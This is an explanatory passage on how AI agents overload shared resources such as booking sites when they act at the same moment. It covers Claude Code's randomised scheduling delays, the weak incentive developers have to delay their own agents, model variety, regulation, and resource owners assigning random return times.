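Developers have a clear reason to spread load on their own services. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent, because many scheduled tasks would otherwise call its API at the same moment. Most repeating tasks start late, by up to half the time between runs or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter. An evenly spaced task has the same delay every time. One-off tasks set for the hour or half-hour start up to 90 seconds early. If these tasks also visit other websites, those sites benefit too.

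The incentive is weaker when the overloaded resource belongs to someone else, as in the clinic example. Suppose 10,000 agents use a booking site and one developer's model runs 1,000 of them. The developer could make each of its agents wait five minutes, which would delay its users by 5,000 minutes in total. If this shortened the queue by one minute for everyone, all users together would save 10,000 minutes, but the developer's own users would save only 1,000 and so lose 4,000 overall. Its users would gain only if it ran more than half of the agents on the site, assuming that delaying the same 1,000 agents had the same effect.

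Variety has a similar problem, because a company that chooses a less accurate model to be different suffers the consequences of the model's mistakes, while other companies share the benefit of less crowding. Hatmi likewise argues that companies lack the incentive to make these changes without regulation. A large customer such as a government could require several models for its own agents, but it couldn't control which models others use.

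The resource's owner can set limits or prices without the developers' consent, but it can't easily make agents draw private random numbers, because it sees requests only after the agents have chosen when to send them. It could instead give each agent a random time to return and refuse earlier requests, which would spread the load whatever model the agent uses. When many small resources face the same problem, public bodies would be better placed to require delays inside the agents, as Britain did with chargers.
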